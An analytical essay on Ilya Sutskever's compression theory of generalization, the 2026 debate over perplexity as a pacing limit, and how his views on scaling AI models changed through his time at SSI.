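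The sentiment neuron is a small example, since a reviewer's mood helps predict the reviewer's next words. But loss is an average over all tokens, and the criminal's name is only one of them. Suppose the novel has 100,000 tokens and eight equally likely suspects. Knowing the criminal instead of guessing saves 3 bits, while predicting ordinary phrasing better by 0.01 bits per token saves 1,000 bits. A model's loss could therefore fall a long way without the model solving a mystery. The model could also name the criminal without reasoning if its training text included a plot summary.

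One reply is that once a model has learned spelling, grammar and style, it can lower its loss further only by learning harder things. The GPT series fits this account, but the account doesn't predict how low the loss must go before a particular kind of reasoning appears. GPT-3 predicted text far better than its predecessors, but it still scored close to chance on the ANLI reasoning test.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2.30 is a perplexity of about 10. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* proves that if a transformer of a common type predicts at least one sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that it gets wrong despite very low perplexity.

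### The compression argument

Sutskever presented a more formal theory in August 2023 in his talk "An Observation on Generalization" at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* reports that, while choosing a topic, he realized there was a lot of research he couldn't talk about. He settled on ideas from about 2016.

Sutskever started with the difference between supervised and unsupervised learning. In supervised learning, the counting argument guarantees that low training error leads to low error on new cases, given enough examples. In unsupervised learning, people train a network on one task, such as predicting text, and use it for another, such as judging reviews, but they had no guarantee that this would work. Kim (2024), in slides on *An Observation on Generalization*, describes the worry in terms of regret,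 meaning that existing methods might be far worse than the best possible one without anyone knowing.

Sutskever's answer relies on the equivalence of prediction and compression. In an efficient code, a token that the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/4 takes 2 bits, and one with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit. The sum of these lengths is the model's total loss on the text in bits, so a better predictor makes a smaller file.

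Now take two datasets, X and Y. X might be a huge collection of unlabeled text, and Y the task that people care about. If a good compressor C handles them together, then

|C(X, Y)| < |C(X)| + |C(Y)|

whenever they have patterns in common, where the vertical bars mean file size. Knowledge of English gained from novels, for example, helps compress film reviews. The saving measures what the compressor has found in common between X and Y, and a better compressor finds more.

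The theoretical limit is Kolmogorov complexity. K(X) is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs X. For any compressor C,

K(X) ≤ |C(X)| + K(C) + a constant

because one program that outputs X is simply the decompressor together with the compressed file. Similarly, K(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that outputs Y when given X. Anyone who found that program would have extracted everything in X that helps with Y, and so would have nothing to regret.

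No algorithm can compute K in general, so Sutskever proposed large neural networks as an approximation. A network can carry out many kinds of computation, and SGD searches through its possible parameters somewhat as an ideal compressor would search through programs. It is enough to compress all the data together, because K(X, Y) equals K(X) + K(Y|X) up to a small correction. In practice, that means training one network to predict all of it. Sutskever expected larger networks to generalize better because they should come closer to the ideal compressor.

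A large network can produce a small file, even though the receiver needs the network to decompress it, because the sender can transmit the training program instead of the trained network. The receiver starts from the same random parameters, decodes some text, trains on it and uses the improved network to decode the next part. The size of the file then depends on how quickly the network learns. Sending GPT-3's trained parameters would take 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each, while its 300 billion training tokens compress to about 0.75 trillion bits, at roughly 2.5 bits per token.

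A harder problem, similar to the detective-novel problem but on a larger scale, is that the theory measures compression by total bits. Suppose the best possible compression of X takes 10 trillion bits. A compressor that comes within 0.01% of that can still use a billion more bits than necessary. If Y is only a million bits long, the compressor could have missed every useful connection between X and Y.

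### Image GPT

Sutskever acknowledged that one can explain GPT's abilities without his theory. The web contains many questions followed by answers, so a model that predicts web text learns to answer questions from these examples. He therefore offered evidence from images.

*Generative Pretraining from Pixels* (2020), by Chen, Radford and colleagues, with Sutskever as last author, described Image GPT. This transformer treats a picture as a long row of pixels and predicts each one from those before it. It was trained without labels, and its design did not specify that pictures are two-dimensional. To test what it had learned, the researchers froze its parameters and trained a linear classifier on its internal values, a method called a linear probe.

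The probe scored 96.3% on CIFAR-10, and fine-tuning the whole model raised this to 99.0%. OpenAI's *Image GPT* page gives 95.3% for SimCLR, a rival method that also learned without labels. On the harder ImageNet, Image GPT scored 72.0%, below SimCLR's 76.5%. Models that predicted pixels better generally had more useful internal values, which supports Sutskever's theory. But when two models had the same loss, the larger one tended to do better on the probe, so size helped in ways that loss didn't measure.

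Sutskever admitted that his theory doesn't explain why a linear probe works. Good compression might require information about what a picture shows, but that information needn't be in a form a simple classifier can use. *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?* recounts an audience member's objection that the order of the data matters when training a network but not for Kolmogorov complexity. Real networks may also be far from the ideal. In 2025 Sutskever said that models generalize much worse than people.

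*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), by Marc Finzi, Andrew Gordon Wilson and colleagues, gives a narrower but firmer result, an upper limit on the gap between a language model's loss on its training text and its expected loss on new text. The limit depends on the number of parameters per training token, how much the loss varies, and how much accuracy the model loses when its parameters are stored in fewer bits. Under the Chinchilla rule, the number of parameters per token stays constant as models grow. The researchers found that the other two quantities shrink, so the limit on the gap gets smaller.

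Unlike Sutskever's argument, this gives a bound that researchers can calculate for real models. But the bound only covers how well a model predicts similar text, and Sutskever was trying to explain why prediction helps with other tasks.

### The dispute over perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, described pre-training as training a compressor in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), and said most other methods harness the intelligence this produces. To decide when AI development should slow down, he proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

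Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, endorsed the measure on November 30 as the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

OpenAI also published the loss (log-perplexity) of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for more recent models. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

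The same data show that loss misses some gains in capability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training, including reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability.

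Kaplan (2026), who had helped lead the original research on scaling laws, replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it is a poor basis for a limit because it ignores reinforcement learning and is easy to game. A limit on loss would also push laboratories to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

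*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a simple example of gaming such a limit. A developer could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give probability zero to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

Sutskever's argument also isn't enough to justify a limit on perplexity. If he is right, a model with a low enough loss must understand a great deal. But a safety limit assumes that a model with a higher loss can't do anything too dangerous, and the comparison between GPT-4o and o3 is evidence against that. Larsen and colleagues still favor a limit as one part of a broader agreement, because it would slow one source of progress. However, they think it plausible that further training could turn an existing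 pre-trained model into a superhuman AI researcher.

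## How his view of scaling changed from 2021 to 2026

Sutskever's first doubts about scaling were about data. In October 2021, he spoke with Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, while still OpenAI's chief scientist. According to Shein (2022), in *The Future of AI and Language Models*, he said compute and data have to grow together. The Chinchilla paper reached a similar conclusion about five months later. There was plenty of data for ordinary language, but much less for specialized subjects. To keep progressing, he said, people would have to find more creative ways to use compute to make up for missing data. He also thought researchers were nowhere close to using their compute efficiently, so better methods could still bring huge progress.

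### The end of easy scaling

By April 2023 he expected scaling itself to slow down. In the Stanford eCorner interview *The Future of Deep Learning* (2023), he explained that growth from GPT-1 to GPT-3 had been so fast because companies already owned large data centers and only had to decide to reallocate the machines to single training runs. The largest runs had since become so big that further growth meant building new data centers, which takes time.

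The interviewer asked about Sam Altman's remark that larger language models had reached their limits. Sutskever guessed that Altman meant the end of "easy scaling". Sutskever said a larger network would of course be better, but would take a lot of effort and money. He still expected robust progress from a few big improvements and many small ones in other parts of the technology.

That view concerned cost and speed, and it didn't imply a limit on what larger networks could do. He named unreliability as a different possible weakness in his first interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, also while he was at OpenAI. Patel asked him to imagine that language models had created little economic value by 2030. Sutskever thought this unlikely, but said the best explanation would be that the models were unreliable and people still had to double-check every answer.

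### One internet

Sutskever went further after leaving OpenAI and co-founding SSI. *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024), a Reuters article from November 2024, reported that he had told Reuters the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. "Plateaued" is the reporters' word. He may have meant that loss had stopped falling, that a lower loss no longer made models much more useful, or that further gains cost too much. The direct quotation is milder: "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever."

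Three people with knowledge of the matter also told Hu and Tong that major laboratories had run into delays and disappointing results while trying to beat GPT-4. The laboratories were turning to test-time compute, which means letting a finished model do more calculation on each question, for example by generating several answers and choosing the best. OpenAI's o1 model, released that September, used this approach. CFG, a European think tank, responded to the claim of a plateau by arguing that pre-training is only one part of development, so progress could continue and compute could remain as important as before.

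In December 2024, Sutskever spoke at NeurIPS, where he had also given his 2014 talk, when the conference was called NIPS. According to a transcript, *Pre training Is Dead*, he said that pre-training as we know it "will unquestionably end". He argued that better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters keep increasing compute, but data isn't growing, because "we have but one internet". He compared data to a fossil fuel.

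Under the Chinchilla rule, 100 times the compute calls for 10 times as much text. A developer who starts with Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would need 14 trillion after one such increase and 140 trillion after two. People don't write fast enough to keep up for long. But that doesn't establish when developers will run out of text, and it matters only if each increase requires new human text. Developers can also reuse text, select it better, generate more of it with models, or find methods for getting more out of each page, as Sutskever had urged in 2021. Maginative's *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods* reports that he drew a parallel with evolutionary biology to suggest that the field might discover new approaches.

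### The age of scaling

Sutskever gave his fullest account in November 2025, in a second interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years. Now, he said, it was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". These labels are loose, since a year earlier he had told Reuters that the 2010s were the age of scaling.

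He explained the age of scaling partly in financial terms. After GPT-3 and the scaling laws, a company could buy more data and compute and be confident of getting a better model. It couldn't be as confident that paying researchers to look for new ideas would produce one. So companies all did much the same thing, and he thought there were now more companies than ideas.

He then asked whether 100 times more scale would transform everything. He said it would certainly make a difference, but he didn't believe it would transform everything. By the formula that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, 100 times the parameters would cut the loss by about 30%, given enough data. But the formula doesn't predict what a model with that lower loss could do, which is what Sutskever was talking about, and he didn't say what would count as a transformation.

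### Two students

He was most bothered that models did very well on hard tests but still made strange mistakes. He described a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model apologizes and introduces a second bug. When the programmer points that one out, it apologizes again and brings back the first.

He offered two possible reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning might make models too narrowly focused. The second is that developers have to choose which tasks to use for it and might take inspiration from public tests, which would make scores improve faster than usefulness. Developers didn't face that choice in pre-training because they used all the data they could get.

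He illustrated this with two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then create variations. The analogy makes it easier to understand how models can score well yet show poor judgment, but it doesn't measure how badly they transfer what they learn.

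Sutskever based this on a broader claim, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A teenager, for example, can learn to drive in about 10 hours. He accepted that evolution has given people much of their ability in sight and movement. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and both are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concluded that people probably have a better way of learning, as well as a better starting point.

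The conclusion is plausible, but evolution could also have supplied general abilities, such as planning, that programmers reuse. Sutskever himself said that human neurons might do more computation than people think, which would make human learning harder to copy. The same uncertainty affected his old argument about 10-layer networks.

His claim that networks generalize far worse than people is in some tension with his 2023 compression argument, which implied that larger networks should generalize better. Both can be true if networks improve with size but remain far behind people, in which case closing the gap through size alone would be expensive.

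### Learning before the final answer

Sutskever remarked that reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute for relatively little learning, and he suggested one way to make it more efficient. One reason for the inefficiency is that the score usually comes only at the end of an attempt, which can take thousands of steps, and training applies that score to every step. If the score is either right or wrong, it carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt was.

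A value function estimates the outcome earlier:

V(s) = the expected final score, starting from situation s

Suppose a model picks an approach to a math problem and has an estimated 60% chance of solving it. After 1,000 steps the approach looks unpromising, and the estimate has fallen to 20%. That 40-point drop is a reason to make the model less likely to choose the approach next time, without waiting for a wrong answer. Similarly, a chess player who loses a piece knows something went wrong long before the game ends.

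Sutskever suspected that emotions partly serve as a value function in people. He had read about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but took hours to decide which socks to wear. A single case recalled from memory is weak evidence about how to build AI. Sutskever also said that a value function only speeds up learning that would be possible without it, so it wouldn't fix poor generalization. He had ideas about how to improve generalization, but declined to discuss them.

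### How much compute a new idea needs

SSI had raised $3 billion, much less than its largest rivals. Sutskever argued that this was enough for research, because important ideas had come from small experiments. AlexNet used two GPUs. Each experiment in the original transformer paper used at most 64 GPUs from 2017, which he guessed would equal about two current ones. He said a laboratory doesn't need the most compute in the world to show that an idea works, though much more compute does help in building the best possible system.

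Patel objected that the transformer became standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how SSI would tell the next transformer from an idea that fails at larger scale. Sutskever replied that SSI had enough compute to convince itself and others, and that rivals spend much of their money running products. Patel pointed to estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever said that larger companies divide their research compute among many more projects.

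His examples are also subject to selection bias. AlexNet and the transformer are famous because they kept working at scale, so they don't show how many other ideas looked as good on a few GPUs and then failed when scaled up.

### The correction on X

Sutskever told Patel that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", though he also said they would continue to improve. Many people took this to mean that scaling was over. Within days he clarified on X that scaling current technology would keep bringing improvements and that progress wouldn't stall, but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025).

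The Decoder described this as walking back his comments. He had at least clearly changed his emphasis from "peter out". The new version is harder to test because he didn't say what was missing or what models would be unable to do without it. The closest he came to a testable claim was his forecast in the interview that AI able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

### His part in reasoning models

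Sutskever had worked on moving beyond pre-training before he left OpenAI. He was listed ninth of the ten authors on *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023). The researchers trained two models to grade solutions to math problems, one using only whether the final answer was right and the other using human judgments of each step. When they used the graders to pick the best of many attempts at each problem, the step-by-step grader chose a correct solution for 78% of the problems and the final-answer grader for 72%. Like a value function, the step-by-step grader gives feedback before a solution is finished, but the researchers didn't use it to train the model that wrote the solutions.

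SSI makes a larger claim, crediting Sutskever in its company description with having "spearheaded the research that led to reasoning models such as OpenAI o1". The description appears in a joint press release of July 2026, published by NVIDIA (2026).

Some outside evidence supports this. In November 2023, The Information reported that Sutskever had led a technical breakthrough and that Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor had used it to build a model called Q*. Hu and Tong give Q* as an earlier name for o1. OpenAI's published credits for o1 list Sutskever among the foundational contributors but name others as the project's leaders. He left OpenAI four months before the model came out. It seems more likely that he played an important early role than that he led the finished project.

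### A big computer for SSI

In the same press release, Nvidia and SSI announced that Nvidia had invested in SSI and would supply it with Vera Rubin chips, Nvidia's next generation, to give it about ten times its former compute. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said. The companies didn't disclose the sum, though Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts it at about $5 billion. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* reports that SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips until then, and that Sutskever said the research was about overlooked aspects of how the human brain works.

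Sutskever had not given up on scale. He had told Patel that a laboratory can find an idea with modest compute but needs much more to build the best system. Buying a big computer after finding an idea follows from that view rather than reversing it, and also matches what he said at OpenAI after the Dota 2 match in 2017.

Sutskever changed his opinion of the existing recipe. In 2014 he told his audience that a big dataset and a very big network guarantee success. By 2025 he thought that even 100 times more of the current recipe would leave something important missing. He still mostly believes in scale, but now he thinks the right method has to be found first. This condition makes his belief harder to refute, since he can explain any disappointing result by saying that someone scaled the wrong thing. SSI has published neither its method nor any results, so outsiders can't yet judge whether it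 has found the right method.

Rumors of a first SSI model spread in August. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, traced them to a podcast in which Gavin Baker, an SSI investor, said the company planned a release that month. Martin Casado, a partner at another of SSI's investors, then praised a new model without naming it. Globes reported speculation that the model could update its own parameters while reading, which would fit Sutskever's interest in systems that keep learning after release. By early December, apparently no one had reported a release.

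### What happened in 2026

Some of the year's results count against the idea that existing methods are running out. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The student with 10,000 hours of practice seems a poor model for this, because no amount of drilling on solved problems provides the proof of an open one.

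Scaling also still seemed to improve models. In October, Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind had credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organizational investment.

OpenAI's loss figures are the most direct evidence on the plateau claim. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham date the sharp acceleration to February 2026. Loss was still falling only slowly when Hu and Tong wrote, so "plateaued" was a fair, if exaggerated, description at the time, though it soon became outdated. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that pre-training is still improving. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports from Pachocki's post that a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

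Sutskever's view has support too. Also in November, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose answers people can verify and its performance on open-ended ones. Sutskever would expect roughly this if models get much of their skill from heavy practice on tasks with clear scores, and mathematics in Lean has about the clearest score there is. We also can't tell from a great proof how many examples a model needed to become good at mathematics, so such a proof doesn't weaken his claim that people learn from far fewer.

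Laboratories changed their models' size, data, training methods and reinforcement learning together, so none of this isolates the effect of pre-training with the old recipe. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't show which change mattered most. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to separate the effects for models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with equally good pre-training, scores on an index of general capability rose about 52% as fast as the overall trend, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. So roughly half of the progress didn't require better prediction. Ivanov isn't sure that the figure applies to the leading closed models.

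Even a fall in pre-training loss can come from new ideas. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a member of METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, who thinks a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. Pachocki wrote of an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pre-training, and thought a similar one could come as soon as 2027. If new methods caused most of the fall in loss, the fall contradicts the word "plateaued" but is consistent with Sutskever's advice to return to research. He had told Patel that "souped-up pre-training", with a different recipe, might come next.

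No laboratory has published a proper test, which would keep the method fixed, increase the scale 100-fold, and compare the smaller and larger models on open-ended work and on how quickly they learn something new.

### Whether the view suits his company

In November 2024, Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* pointed out that SSI had far less money than its competitors, so it was in Sutskever's interest to say that scaling had plateaued. Investors have little reason to back a small laboratory unless new ideas matter more than size. Sutskever has kept his method secret, which makes it harder to dismiss the suspicion that self-interest influenced his claim.

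But some of his doubts are older than SSI. He talked about scarce data in 2021 and slower scaling in 2023, when OpenAI was raising billions for larger models and had good reason to promise the opposite. Other leading researchers have also expected to need more than scale. *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026), a collection of their opinions, quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying that only about half of his laboratory's effort goes into scaling, and John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, as saying that "it's hard to know what we need". Dario Amodei was more confident that the existing trend would be enough.

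His older statements don't completely clear him of the suspicion of self-interest. At OpenAI he said that larger networks would be slower and more expensive to build. He began saying that they would lack something important only when he was running a company that proposed to supply it.
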